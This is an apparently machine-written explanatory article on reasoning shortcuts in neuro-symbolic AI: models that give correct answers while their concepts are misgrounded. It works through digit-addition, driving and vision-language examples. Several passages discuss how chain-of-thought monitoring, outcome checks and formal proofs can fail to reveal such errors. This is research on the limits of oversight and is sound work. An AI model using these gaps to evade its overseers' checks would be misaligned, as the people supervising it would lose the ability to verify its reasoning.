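# Reasoning shortcuts as a model of coherent reasoning over misgrounded concepts in capable AI

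## What reasoning shortcuts are and why they matter for oversight

A reasoning shortcut is a solution that gives correct answers and satisfies every rule imposed on the model, but relies on concepts whose meanings don't match their names. The term comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks that learn from examples with explicit logical rules written by people. Researchers noticed the effect in these systems as early as 2018 and began to treat it formally in 2023. It is not yet known whether large language models also use reasoning shortcuts. The question matters to anyone who has to supervise an AI system without being able to look up what its internal concepts stand for.

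Reasoning shortcuts are best understood in neuro-symbolic predictors, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes as two parts in sequence. The concept extractor, usually a neural network, takes a raw input such as a photograph and outputs concepts, which are named intermediate properties like "pedestrian present" or "this digit is a 4". The inference layer then derives the answer from those concepts by fixed rules, for instance that a car must stop for a pedestrian, or that the answer is the sum of two digits. Developers write these rules in advance, so only the extractor has to learn.

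The model usually learns from inputs paired only with final answers, because labels for the concepts themselves are expensive to collect. Developers supply the name "4" and the rule that uses it, and they expect training to connect the name to the right images. A concept's grounding is the connection between its name and the things in the input that make the model apply it. A concept is misgrounded when the model applies it to something other than what its name means.

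*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) showed that answer labels alone are not, in general, enough to determine the intended concepts. Before then, the loose consensus in the field was that good rules would produce good concepts, and that any odd ones were accidents of training. A mismatch between a concept's name and its meaning is easy to overlook because people are used to ordinary logic programming, where the programmer decides both what a symbol is called and how the program uses it, so name and meaning match by construction.

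### Four digits and two sums

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues illustrate the point with a cut-down version of MNIST-Add, a standard benchmark in which a model must add two handwritten digits shown in separate images. Suppose the training set has only two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. The extractor processes each image separately and outputs a digit from 0 to 9, and the inference layer adds the two digits. The training data includes the sums but no labels for the individual images.

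The intended solution reads every digit correctly. Another solution reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and it fits the training set equally well:

| Images | Intended reading | Shortcut reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (training) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 3 and 2 (training) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 4 and 2 (new) | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

Training does not favor the first solution. In the probabilistic designs, the extractor outputs a probability for each possible digit, and the inference layer computes the probability of the sum 9 by adding the probabilities of all the digit pairs that make 9 (0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on). Training adjusts the network to raise that total. An extractor that assigns probability 1 to "3 and 6" brings the total to 1, and so does one that assigns probability 1 to "4 and 5". Both scores are the best possible, so further training on the same examples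 will not move the network from one solution to the other.

The shortcut in the table is one of 59 wrong readings that fit the training set perfectly. The image of the 4 can be read as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as the image of the 5 is read as 9 minus that digit, which gives ten possibilities. The image of the 3 can be read as any digit from 0 to 5, as long as the image of the 2 is read as 5 minus that digit, which gives six. Together these give 60 readings, including the correct one.

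The new pair, a 4 and a 2, exposes the shortcut in the table because it combines two digits that never appeared together in training. This is a small distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or tasks in training and those that come later. But the new pair does not expose every shortcut. A model that reads 4 as 1, 5 as 8, 3 as 0 and 2 as 5 gets both training sums right and also gets the correct sum, 6, for the new pair. Six of the sixty readings pass this test, and five of those six are wrong.

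More examples do fix the problem here. Marconato and colleagues add two: a pair of 5s with the answer 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the answer 8. The model can get 10 from the pair of 5s only if it reads 5 as 5. That determines how it must read the 4, the second example determines the 3, and the 3 determines the 2. Other rules leave room for confusion however much data the model trains on. For example, if a car must stop for either a pedestrian or a red light, a driving model can confuse the two.

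How much a reasoning shortcut matters depends on what people want from the model. If they want only correct sums on pairs like the training pairs, it does no harm, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge. It causes problems when someone relies on the concepts themselves. A user who shows the model a 4 and a 5 and asks why the answer was 9 gets the explanation "3 plus 6". A developer who reuses the extractor for another task inherits its misreadings, and *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) also locates the danger in later tasks that use the same concepts.

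### What people can grade

The digit model went wrong under outcome supervision, which means training or grading a system by its final answer alone. The most direct remedy is concept supervision, which means training on labels for the concepts present in an input, such as "4" for an image of a 4. This works, but Marconato and colleagues note that in the worst case developers have to label every possible combination of concepts, because a flexible enough extractor can fit the labelled combinations and still go wrong on the rest. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

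Language models have no separate list of concepts to label, but many write text, called a chain of thought, before their answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as a chance for overseers to read a system's reasoning in human language and look for an intent to misbehave. The text also makes process supervision possible, which means training or grading a model by its intermediate steps. Process supervision is different from concept supervision, though the two are easily confused. In the digit example, a grader who sees the text but not the images will give "3 + 6 = 9" full marks because the arithmetic is correct, even if the model misread the digits.

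Label-free consistency training uses no outside labels. It rewards a model for making judgements that agree with one another, for example by penalising it for rating both a statement and its negation as true. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar toy case. A model receives three images of single digits, and training requires only that its outputs for the first two add up to its output for the third. Outputting 0 for every image meets this requirement, since 0 + 0 = 0.

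*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes models that satisfy their rules trivially, such as the all-zero model, from models that satisfy them under a different interpretation, such as the model that reads 4 as 3. The all-zero model's failure is easy to notice, but the other model appears to work because it outputs four different digits for four different images.

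Internal agreement can also determine more than the toy example suggests. Suppose the training set contained every triple of single digits in which the first two add up to the third, and the model read all three images in the same way. To satisfy every sum, its reading of 2 would have to be twice its reading of 1, its reading of 3 three times, and so on up to 9. No reading can exceed 9, so the model must read 1 as either 0 or 1. It therefore reads either every digit as 0 or every digit correctly, and a developer who rules out the first case has determined the reading of every digit without labelling any. How much internal agreement determines depends on how tightly the judgements constrain each other.

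### The argument by analogy

The case for taking reasoning shortcuts seriously outside neuro-symbolic AI runs as follows.

1. People who oversee capable AI systems often have little to go on except whether the answers are right, whether the system complies with its rules, and whether its outputs agree with one another.
2. In neuro-symbolic models, correct answers, compliance and agreement do not in general fix what the concepts mean.
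3. So they may not fix what the concepts mean in capable AI either.

The first premise is often true, but not always. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. That other evidence can be substantial, since developers read chains of thought and can examine a network's internal activity. But it may become scarcer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports on two proxies for monitorability: how capable models are without a written chain of thought, and how much they can control what they write in one. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but still concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chains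 of thought as they become more intelligent.

The second premise is better supported, because for neuro-symbolic models it rests on proofs as well as experiments. In practice, as Marra and colleagues explain, a correct final answer does not establish that a system interpreted its symbols as the user's specification intended. The premise includes the words "in general" because there are exceptions, such as the digit model with four training pairs.

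The conclusion about capable AI depends on how closely such AI resembles the systems in which reasoning shortcuts have been studied. Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to two conditions. The rules must allow the right answer to follow from the wrong concepts, and the extractor must be flexible enough to learn those concepts. Large neural networks are flexible enough. It is much less clear whether their training tasks constrain their concepts as loosely as two sums constrain four digits, so the conclusion is stated only as a possibility.

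### Errors, lies and spurious correlations

A model that answers 7 when shown a 4 and a 2 could have gone wrong in several ways, and they call for different checks.

It might have made a reasoning error by reading 4 and 2 correctly and then adding them wrongly. Checking the arithmetic would catch this error, but the shortcut model passes the same check because its arithmetic (3 + 4 = 7) is correct.

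A reasoning shortcut differs from a lie, which requires a gap between what a system represents as true and what it reports. A lying digit model would register a 4 and a 2, and so a sum of 6, but output 7 to mislead. The shortcut model would show an inspector the same "3" it used in the sum, so a method that looks for differences between a model's internal state and its statements would find none. A misgrounded concept can still mislead people as badly as a lie can.

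The model might instead have relied on an ordinary spurious correlation, a feature of the input that accompanied the answer in training but was unrelated to it. If every training pair that summed to 7 had come on grey paper, a model could learn to answer 7 whenever the paper was grey and ignore the digits. Developers can address this by collecting data in which paper colour and sum vary independently. That would not fix the shortcut model, which looks at the pen strokes and applies the right rule to what it extracts, but reads 4 as 3. Marconato and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations, which tie low-level features to answers, from reasoning shortcuts, which misuse concepts whose meaning differs from the intended one.

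### Harnad's older question

The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in a 1990 paper, underlies all this. It is the question of how the symbols in an artificial system could have meaning in themselves, and not only because a human interprets them. Harnad illustrated it with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he aimed the problem only at symbolic AI, whereas the philosopher John Searle had aimed his earlier Chinese Room argument at neural networks as well. Harnad was hopeful about a solution and suggested a hybrid of symbols and neural networks.

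Neuro-symbolic predictors are hybrids of roughly that kind, and their symbols connect to images, not only to other symbols. Reasoning shortcuts show that a symbol can still be connected to the wrong part of the world. Harnad distinguished discriminating, which is giving different symbols to different kinds of thing, from identifying, which is giving each kind the symbol that stands for it. A system that outputs "cat" for every horse and "horse" for every cat discriminates between them perfectly but misidentifies both.

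The model that reads 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1 and 4 is in the same position, because it gives four different images four different digits, all wrong. Other shortcuts fail even to discriminate between some images. Reading 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 also fits both training sums, although it gives the images of the 5 and the 2 the same digit. Outcome supervision enforces only as much discrimination as the answers require, and any identification is a by-product.

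For any system that reasons with concepts, an overseer needs to know what fixes the concepts' meanings and whether anyone would notice if those meanings were wrong. In the digit model, two sums constrain the meanings but leave sixty possible readings, and anyone who can recognise a 4 could notice the mistake by comparing the model's digits with the images. The same questions apply to a driving model, a chain of thought and a language model trained on its own coherent labels. In those cases, things other than sums constrain the meanings, and it may be harder to find someone who can check them.

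## A driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights

Two extra training pairs ruled out every shortcut in the digit model, but a driving model can keep its shortcuts even when its training data is complete. The standard example comes from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam frames that Xu and colleagues released in 2020. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and for 21 yes-or-no concepts that explain them, such as "road clear" and "red light".

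Marconato and colleagues' 2026 survey reduces the task to a choice between going and stopping. The inference layer's only rule is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The concept extractor predicts whether each frame shows a pedestrian and whether it shows a red light. The training data pairs each frame with "go" or "stop" and has no labels for the two concepts.

Suppose the extractor learns to report a red light whenever the frame shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never to report a pedestrian. The table compares this "red-for-both" model with a correct one and with one that swaps the two concepts.

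| Frame shows | Right answer | Correct model reports | Red-for-both model reports | Swapped model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light | Red light | Pedestrian |
| Both | Stop | Both | Red light | Both |

All three models give the right answer in all four rows. These are the only possible combinations, so more frames would only repeat them. The models differ in the reasons they give. When the red-for-both model stops for a child on a crossing, it explains the stop by citing a red light that isn't there.

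### Why more training does not help

The function f* maps each frame to the concepts it really contains, and the rule β turns concepts into an answer. The right answer for a frame x is therefore β(f*(x)). Developers wrote the same β into the model, but the model has to learn its own extractor f, so its answer is β(f(x)).

Training maximises the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the right answers. According to a theorem in the survey, the likelihood is highest exactly when β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for all training frames, except possibly a set with probability zero. This condition requires the answers to match, but it does not require f to equal f*.

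If β gave a different answer for every combination of concepts, the condition would force f and f* to agree, because each answer would correspond to only one combination. But the stop rule gives the same answer for three combinations. If the correct extractor is changed to report "red light" instead of "pedestrian" for pedestrian-only frames, the answer is still "stop" and the likelihood does not change. At least two extractors therefore have the best possible score, as in the digit example. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the extractor. The theorem holds even with unlimited data, so a larger sample would not solve the problem.

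The survey also reports a result by Yang and colleagues (2024) that the loss on the answers can be zero while the loss on the concepts grows without limit. This can happen when the extractor is flexible and the rules allow more than one combination of concepts for at least one answer.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this argument into a count. They work with concept remappings. A remapping α is a function from the concepts that are really in the frame to the concepts that the model reports, and correct grounding makes it the identity. Each "reports" column in the table above is one remapping. The number of deterministic shortcuts is

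Σ_α 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ] − 1

The sum runs over every remapping α that the extractor can learn. A remapping adds 1 if, for each combination g of true concepts in the training data, the reported concepts lead to the same answer as the true ones, and 0 otherwise. The final −1 removes the identity remapping. "Deterministic" means the extractor gives a single report for each combination.

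The sum is easier to compute when the data contains every combination and the extractor can learn any remapping. If n combinations share an answer, the model can map each one to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. Multiplying these counts across all the answers gives the total. In the driving task, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 optimal remappings, of which one is the identity and 26 are shortcuts.

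Exclusive-or, a common test case, is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Two combinations of bits give each answer, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 optimal remappings. One of these leaves every combination unchanged, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

The number of optimal remappings grows very fast. For the full BDD-OIA task, with its 21 concepts and four actions, the 2023 paper counts 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ × 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷ × 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷, or about 10⁹⁰³.

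The formula doesn't count extractors that split their probability between several reports. In designs based on probabilistic logic, any blend of two optimal remappings is also optimal, so if there are two, there are infinitely many. Many extractors can't represent such blends, however, because they predict each concept independently. If one of these, shown a pedestrian, gave "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of one half each, the probability of "neither" would be a quarter, and so would the probability of "go". The model scores better if it puts all its probability on one report, even a wrong one. This is one reason low confidence is a poor warning sign here. According to the survey, neuro-symbolic models in practice tend to be very confident even about badly grounded concepts.

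### The ambulance

All 26 shortcuts make no mistakes in ordinary driving, but their behavior elsewhere depends on the next rule that uses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine a developer who reuses the extractor in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. In the journal version of the survey, they let the vehicle proceed if there is an emergency and no pedestrian is on the street. When the red-for-both model meets a pedestrian during an emergency, it outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

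The outcome of this scenario follows from logic alone and was not tested in an experiment. There are only 26 shortcuts, so each can be checked. Assume that in an emergency the ambulance stops only when the extractor reports a pedestrian. Under 15 of the shortcuts, the extractor misses pedestrians in at least one kind of frame, and the ambulance drives at them. Under another eight, it always reports real pedestrians but also reports one at a red light where nobody is standing, so the ambulance stops unnecessarily. The remaining three cause no mistakes under either rule.

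Training the model on ordinary driving and emergencies together could have prevented this confusion, because only four of the 27 remappings fit both rules, and all four map pedestrians correctly. The survey calls this multi-task learning, in which the same concepts have to satisfy more than one rule. It requires the developer to think of the emergency in advance.

A safety proof can fail in the same way. Developers can use automated reasoning to check a property such as "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian", but the check relies on the extractor to define "pedestrian". The red-for-both model never labels anything a pedestrian, so the property is trivially true of it. The proof would be formally valid but wouldn't show that the car stops for real pedestrians.

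Experiments on other tasks provide evidence that misgrounded concepts transfer badly. The survey cites earlier work in which neuro-symbolic models struggled to learn a series of tasks that shared concepts, because of shortcuts they had learned along the way.

### Four conditions

The count can change with the rules, the coverage of the data, the training objective and the class of models the extractor can learn.

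The rules have the most direct effect on whether shortcuts are possible. Suppose that instead of "stop" or "go" the model had to output 0, 1, 2 or 3, with a different number for each combination of pedestrian and red light. Every answer would then have exactly one explanation, so no shortcut would be possible. Extra rules can also help. The survey suggests adding the rule that a red light and a green light never appear together. A model that reads green lights correctly could then no longer mistake a pedestrian in front of a green light for a red light. Other tasks have no rules to add. For example, the rule for adding digits is already complete, and changing it would make it a different operation.

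The remapping only has to get right the combinations that appear in the training data. If no training frame shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the extractor can report anything for that combination, including "neither", and there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 optimal remappings. Training data that covers every combination still leaves 27.

The training objective so far rewards only right answers. Developers can add a reconstruction term, which rewards the model for rebuilding the input from its concepts. The model then has to give different reports for different combinations. It can still permute its reports for the three "stop" combinations in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. One of these is correct, so five shortcuts remain, including the swapped model but not the red-for-both model. Reconstruction is also hard with street scenes, where a pedestrian is a small part of a cluttered picture.

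Concept labels also change the objective, and can eliminate every shortcut. Labelling the concepts in pedestrian-only frames cuts the 27 optimal remappings to nine. Labelling two of the three "stop" combinations leaves three remappings, and labelling all three combinations leaves only the identity.

The model class can make an even bigger difference without any labels. If one part of the network receives only the traffic light as input and another only the places where people might be, the output for the light can no longer depend on pedestrians. When the frame shows neither a pedestrian nor a red light, both parts must output "absent", or the car would stop. When only a pedestrian appears, the part for the light still outputs "absent", so the other part must output "present" for the car to stop. The same argument works for a red light on its own. Only the identity mapping is left, so the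 driving task has no shortcuts.

Exclusive-or is harder to fix, because one shortcut remains even when each part reads one bit. Flipping both bits leaves every answer unchanged, since two bits differ exactly when their opposites differ.

| Condition, with every combination in the data | Shortcuts, driving rule | Shortcuts, exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor can learn any remapping | 26 | 15 |
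| Perfect reconstruction required | 5 | 3 |
| Each concept read from its own part of the input | 0 | 1 |

The survey describes a result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) that explains part of this difference. It applies when the same network reads every part of the input separately, as when one digit reader handles both images of a sum. If filling every position with the same concept value gives a different answer for each value, as with 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, then driving the answer error towards zero also drives the concept error towards zero. With two positions, the bound on the concept error shrinks as the square root of the answer error, so the concepts may improve much more slowly than the answers. Exclusive-or does not meet this condition, because two zeros and two ones both give 0.

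The four conditions also interact. If every red light in the training data appears with a pedestrian, the driving network with separate parts can always label the red light "absent" without making errors about when to stop, because the pedestrian already accounts for every stop. Separate parts are also hard to build for dashcam footage, because someone has to mark where each object is or an object detector has to estimate it, and the detector's errors then enter the training.

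### What the theorems assume

The basic result assumes that the concepts capture everything in the frame that bears on the answer. The count also assumes that each frame contains one definite combination of concepts and that each combination leads to one definite answer. Both results assume that the developers' rules are correct and that the extractor can learn any function.

If there are no deterministic shortcuts, then every model with maximum likelihood has the right concepts. This requires one more assumption, that the inference layer gets no benefit from spreading probability over concepts that imply different answers. Probabilistic logic satisfies this assumption, as do some designs based on fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

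Real driving doesn't fully satisfy several of these assumptions. A figure in fog may or may not be a pedestrian, and 21 concepts don't cover every reason to brake. Neither problem makes the model more likely to learn the right concepts. If the same concepts can lead to different answers, the 2023 paper shows that there may be optimal models that are not blends of deterministic ones, so a count of zero would no longer rule out shortcuts. The assumption of unlimited flexibility, by contrast, may make the count overstate the risk, because real networks learn some remappings far more easily than others, while the count weights bizarre and natural remappings equally.

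### Shortcuts as symmetries

The pedestrian and the red light are interchangeable because "pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian". *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) builds a general account on this kind of symmetry, treating the problem as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a Sudoku. The network's outputs are the blanks, the concept names are their possible values, and the rules are the constraints. A shortcut is any valid solution other than the intended one. The analysis deals mainly with one-to-one assignments, so it covers the swapped driving model but not the red-for-both model, which uses one name for two things.

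One test for shortcuts is to check, for each pair of concepts, whether swapping them would break a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts. Their counterexample has three outputs with the values 0, 1 and 2, where each output must be one more than the output before it, counting round from 2 to 0. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but shifting all three by one in either direction does not, so the test misses two shortcuts.

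The check is hard in general because showing that no shortcut exists is a coNP-complete problem, and no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. One wrong assignment that satisfies the rules proves that a shortcut exists, and it is easy to verify. For small rule sets, a solver can still search all the possibilities, and Takemura and colleagues give a procedure for this.

Takemura and colleagues' repairs can require only a few labels. In one example, four outputs must form two pairs that each add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy the constraints, and two well-chosen labels are enough to identify the right one. In the driving task, one label would expose the swap. The method depends on rules that someone has written down, and the researchers say it does not cover systems without explicit constraints.

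### What happened on real frames

The 2023 paper also tested the full BDD-OIA task, with about 16,000 training frames and 4,500 test frames. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog, which puts a layer of probabilistic logic on top of a neural extractor. They chose it because it was the only one of their three designs that guaranteed compliance with the rules. BDD-OIA has concept labels, so they could withhold them in training and use them afterwards to grade the concepts.

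The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Each is an average over ten runs and over either the four actions or the 21 concepts.

| Training | Answer score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Answers, plus a term that encourages varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Answers and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Answers, concept labels and the variety term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
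| Extractor trained on concept labels alone, rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Someone who could see only the answer scores would choose the model in the second row, whose concept score is more than 12 points lower than that of any model trained with concept labels. Across the ten runs trained only on answers, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for the answer scores and 6.2 points for the concept scores. Models that were practically indistinguishable by their driving decisions had learned noticeably different concepts, as one would expect if the answers did not determine which concepts a model learns.

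For some actions, the model trained only on answers gave the same report for every true combination of concepts, much as the red-for-both model gives one report for three kinds of frame. Concept labels mostly prevented this, but they failed for left turns because annotators had wrongly marked the features that justify a left turn as absent in many frames.

The theorems describe models with the maximum likelihood, but an answer score of 71 is far from perfect, so some of the concept errors may simply be failures to recognize what is in the frame. Even an extractor trained only on concept labels reached just 60.3, so a fair measure of the missing labels' effect is the gap of about 21 points between 39.4 and 60.5. The averages show that concepts go wrong on real driving data without a matching drop in the answers, but they don't show how often the model confuses pedestrians with red lights.

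### Are shortcuts rare in practice?

The theorems prove that a model can learn a shortcut, but not that it will, so a sceptic can accept them all and still doubt that they matter. Pedestrians and red lights look very different, and a network might more naturally learn to distinguish them. The survey concedes that learning a shortcut is not inevitable and adds that it is difficult to say how common shortcuts are in real applications.

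The best evidence comes from small tasks on which models can get almost everything right. For the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues trained models on three-bit exclusive-or and on adding two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. Besides DeepProbLog, they used Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for breaking the rules during training, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. They trained models until they had 30 near-optimal ones for each design, then checked the concepts.

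On exclusive-or, every model of every design learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of Semantic Loss models and 100% of Logic Tensor Networks did. When the models had to read each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut on either task.

That last result depended on complete data. In another test the models read each digit separately but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, none of which mixed an odd digit with an even one. Semantic Loss then scored 99.3 on the answers and 0.2 on the digits.

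So shortcuts are not rare on these benchmarks, and a preference for simple solutions can lead a network either towards the intended concepts or away from them. In the test with 16 pairs, some of the trained models used only three of the ten digit names. It may well be easier for a network to learn three categories that produce the right sums than to learn ten.

The evidence is limited. The tasks are tiny, and researchers chose them because their rules allow shortcuts. On exclusive-or, the network received the bits themselves rather than images, so the input's appearance could not steer it towards the right interpretation. The number of possible shortcuts also doesn't reliably predict how often models learn them. Digit addition with an unrestricted extractor has more than 10⁷⁸ optimal remappings, only one of which is correct, but about 17% of the Semantic Loss models found it, so training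 clearly does not pick a solution at random. The sceptic is right that something besides the rules pushes models towards particular concepts, but on these benchmarks it was seldom enough to produce the intended ones.

### When the model learns the rules too

So far the developers have supplied the rules and the model has learned only the concepts. Language models learn both from data, which leaves more room for unintended concepts. A driving model that learned its own rule could use "pedestrian" to mean a clear road, adopt the rule "go if and only if there is a pedestrian", and never make a mistake. There were 27 optimal remappings when the rule was fixed, but there are 216 optimal pairs of a remapping and a rule when the rule is learned, and only one of those pairs has the intended concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) call the unintended pairs joint reasoning shortcuts. They studied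 them in concept bottleneck models, neural networks that pass every answer through a layer of named concepts. As Takemura and colleagues summarise the result, Bortolotti and colleagues proved that ruling out all the deterministic joint shortcuts also rules out the rest. The proof covers models with a declared set of concepts, which language models lack.

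## Image models that answer correctly after misreading the picture

The digit and driving models had little besides the answers to learn their concepts from. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, first learns from huge numbers of web images and the text that accompanied them. This stage, called pretraining, could teach the model what "pedestrian" means before it is used for any particular task. A rule that treats pedestrians and red lights alike would then be much less likely to make the model confuse the two.

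### What captions can fix

Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to act partly as concept supervision, because captions name things in the picture. CLIP, a pretrained model, has one network for images and another for text. Training makes the representations of an image and its own caption more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. If CLIP represented pedestrians and red lights identically, it could not match one photograph to "a woman crossing the road" and another to "a red traffic light", and it would score worse in training. Training does not penalise the driving model that reads both as red lights, because both photographs carry the label "stop".

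They also expect pretraining to act as multi-task learning. The word "pedestrian" appears in captions about crossings, shopping streets and accidents, and one interpretation of it has to work for all of them. In the driving example, adding one rule about emergencies cut the number of optimal remappings from 27 to four. Captions add far more constraints, but nobody can count the remappings that remain because those constraints haven't been written down as rules.

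This supervision has gaps, because people write captions for other people and leave out what anyone can see. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, point out that text rarely records spatial relationships and positions, and argue that models therefore struggle to learn them from web data. A caption may mention a spiral, but probably not that it turns clockwise. Pretraining therefore probably grounds the concepts that people often name and leaves others open to misgrounding.

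Marconato and colleagues expect all this but do not prove it. They think it plausible that pretrained models supply good concepts in some domains, but cite evidence that such models miss basic concepts.

### Basic concepts that pretrained models miss

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) provide some of that evidence in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They tested whether pretrained models can replace human annotators by having three models (CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA) label the concepts in three image datasets, then comparing the labels with existing human annotations.

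The labels were best on photographs of birds, where Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 (the share of reported concepts that were present) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of present concepts that it reported). On celebrity faces, the best labeller, LLaVA, had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On computer-rendered scenes of simple coloured objects, the researchers rated CLIP the best of the three labellers, though its precision was only 0.32 and its recall 0.30.

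The simplest pictures gave the worst results, which is odd because pretraining must have covered plenty of colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the rendered scenes looked too different from the pretraining images. If so, the cause is a distribution shift, and a concept that works on photographs can fail on a drawing of the same thing.

They then trained concept bottleneck models on the machine-made labels. On the faces, where the task was to predict the celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other concepts, these models had answer scores of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a model trained on human labels. Their concept scores were 0.32 to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on human labels. On this kind of score, 1 is perfect and guessing usually gives about 0.5, so it is safer to compare the low scores with the human-label score than to read them as error rates.

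These bad concepts arose differently from the driving model's. Most of the designs learned their concepts from the pretrained labeller before they were trained on the answers, so the errors came from the labeller. The final layer then learned to predict the right answers from whatever information the concepts carried.

*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models on Bongard problems, a set of 100 visual puzzles from 1970. Each puzzle shows six simple diagrams on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state the rule that separates them. OpenAI's o1, the best of eight models, solved 43 on average. When given the correct rules and asked to sort the individual diagrams, no model sorted every diagram correctly in more than 30 puzzles.

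The models often solved a puzzle without reading all its diagrams correctly. By a slightly different count, o1 solved 44 puzzles, but there were only 14 of those where it also sorted all the diagrams correctly and included the right rule when asked to list possible ones. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models guess a likely rule from the whole set of diagrams without applying it to each one. They also concede that the puzzles may have been in the training data, in which case a model could have recalled a rule without reading the diagrams.

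One puzzle produced something close to a misgrounded concept. The models had to judge where a circle lay relative to a cavity, but their answers correlated strongly with whether the circle was on the left or right of the whole diagram. They seem to have tied the concept to the wrong feature of the picture.

The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. Debole and colleagues note that bigger labellers might do better. But the models' weaknesses, in spatial relations and unfamiliar kinds of picture, are roughly the ones the caption argument predicts.

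### Trained networks and prompted models

If pretrained concepts are good enough, developers can skip training on the answers. They can prompt a pretrained model to list what a picture shows, then pass the list to a program that computes the answer. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, compared this approach with Scallop, a system that trains neural networks through a program, with only the final answers as labels. The networks in Scallop learn their intermediate concepts, which the paper calls symbols, much as the digit model does.

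The table gives results for three of the five tasks, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the prompted model. The last column gives the share of items in which Scallop's symbols matched the truth, counting only items that Scallop got right and Gemini got wrong.

| Task | Scallop's accuracy | Gemini's accuracy | Scallop's symbols correct, where only Scallop was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relations in a short text) | 40.0% | 76.0% | 0.00 |
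| Leaf (plant species from a photograph) | 81.1% | 40.5% | 0.16, by human judgement |
| CLEVR (questions about rendered objects) | 75.0% | 76.5% | 0.14 |

Stein and colleagues chose this subset to find out why the trained networks sometimes do better. The networks' symbols were almost always wrong in these cases, so the advantage came mainly from wrong symbols that led to right answers, not from more accurate perception.

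The selection also lowers the figures. An item drops out when Gemini extracts the true symbols and the program handles them properly, because Gemini's answer is then right. The subset therefore overrepresents pictures that are hard to read and items on which the program fails. The 0.00 does not mean that Scallop's symbols are wrong whenever its answer is right. Gemini failed on only about a quarter of the CLUTRR and CLEVR items, so the figures for those two tasks cover at most that share of the items. On Leaf, the gap in accuracy implies that the subset contains at least 40% of the items.

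The Leaf figure is also the least certain. The dataset has no labels for the symbols, which are a leaf's margin, shape and texture, so Stein and colleagues showed ten people leaves on which the two systems disagreed. The respondents rejected Scallop's reading 59% of the time for margins, 60% for shapes and 47% for textures, and they hardly agreed with one another on texture. They could judge only what the photographs showed. In another of the paper's examples, Scallop labels a folded leaf "elliptical", which is correct for its species, but the leaf looks oblong in the photograph.

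### When the program is wrong

Stein and colleagues call this behavior symbol hallucination, a broader term than reasoning shortcut. In a reasoning shortcut, the true concepts would also have given the right answer. Symbol hallucination also includes cases where the program is faulty and only wrong symbols give the right answer.

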